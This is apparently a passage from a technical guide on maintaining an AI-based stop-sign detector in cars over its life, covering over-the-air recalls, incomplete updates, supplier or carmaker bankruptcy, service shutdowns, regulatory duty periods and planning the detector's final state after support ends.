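A security weakness can legally count as a safety defect. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. It sent owners the new software on USB sticks. Today an OEM can often deliver new software over the air, but the authorities still treat such a fix as a recall, which requires notices to owners and progress reports.

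In one such case, early in 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a test version of its driving software let them roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs in every direction. An over-the-air update removed the feature. Tesla had programmed it on purpose, so switching it off was simpler than removing behaviour a model has learned from its data.

An update can be installed and still not fix the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention. The following April, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was sufficient, partly because updated cars had crashed. After updating the stop-sign detector, the OEM should therefore keep checking how it performs at the junctions where earlier versions failed, and report those results along with the number of installations.

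The last few per cent of cars to be updated take the most work. If 4% of the 500,000 cars have not installed the repaired model after two months, 20,000 remain. Some have new owners whose addresses the OEM does not know. The OEM can write to registered owners and have workshops install the model at the next service. It should keep the restriction active in each car until that car confirms that the new version is installed.

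### When a supplier, a service or support ends

An incident is much harder to handle if the Tier-1 has gone bankrupt. The escrow copy gives the OEM the data and training program, but the cloud account is in the Tier-1's name, and the provider may suspend it over unpaid bills and later delete its contents. The OEM should have a contractual right to take over the payments. The bankruptcy administrator may also sell the dataset. It may dismiss the people who guard the signing keys too, so the OEM should promptly withdraw the Tier-1's authority to sign detector files.

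Carmakers can also fail. After the American electric-car maker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in 2024, a leasing company agreed to buy more than 3,000 of its cars. Fisker then said it could not transfer the cars' data connection to a server that Fisker did not own. The leasing company eventually negotiated continued access, but private owners with one car each have far less bargaining power.

Services can disappear even when every company is healthy. American mobile operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022, and many older cars lost their connected services. A shutdown could also affect driving functions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives an example requirement that the car update its map from a server at least every 24 hours. If it doesn't, it must not drive fully automatically until it gets an update or can check its position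 against a stored map. The rule is sensible for a day without reception, but if the map provider closes the service for good, every car could lose the function by the next day. The OEM needs a second provider or a planned reduced mode.

It is partly unclear how long the OEM's duties last. ISO/SAE 21434 requires vulnerability management until cybersecurity support ends, and a separate clause covers what happens then. Regulation 155's duties continue until the last car of the type is gone, but Regulation 171 requires yearly reports on a driver-assistance system's operation only until production ends. GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production* summarises a paper's questions about the legal basis on which UN rules can impose duties after production ends, and about which authority they concern.

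The detector will get worse after support ends because the roads will keep changing, so the OEM should choose the detector's final state deliberately. If the map will also go out of date, the last update could limit the detector to showing signs on the dashboard and warning the driver. That update should also stop the cars from uploading recordings. Otherwise, if the OEM later gives up the server's domain name, somebody else could register it, and the cars might keep trying to send their data there.

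Owners need to know the date well in advance because it affects what the car can do and what it is worth. The OEM should keep one signing key and the means to build an emergency update for as long as many of the cars are still on the road. Otherwise, if the labelling firm finds another altered batch in year 16, the OEM can only write to owners asking them to watch for stop signs themselves.
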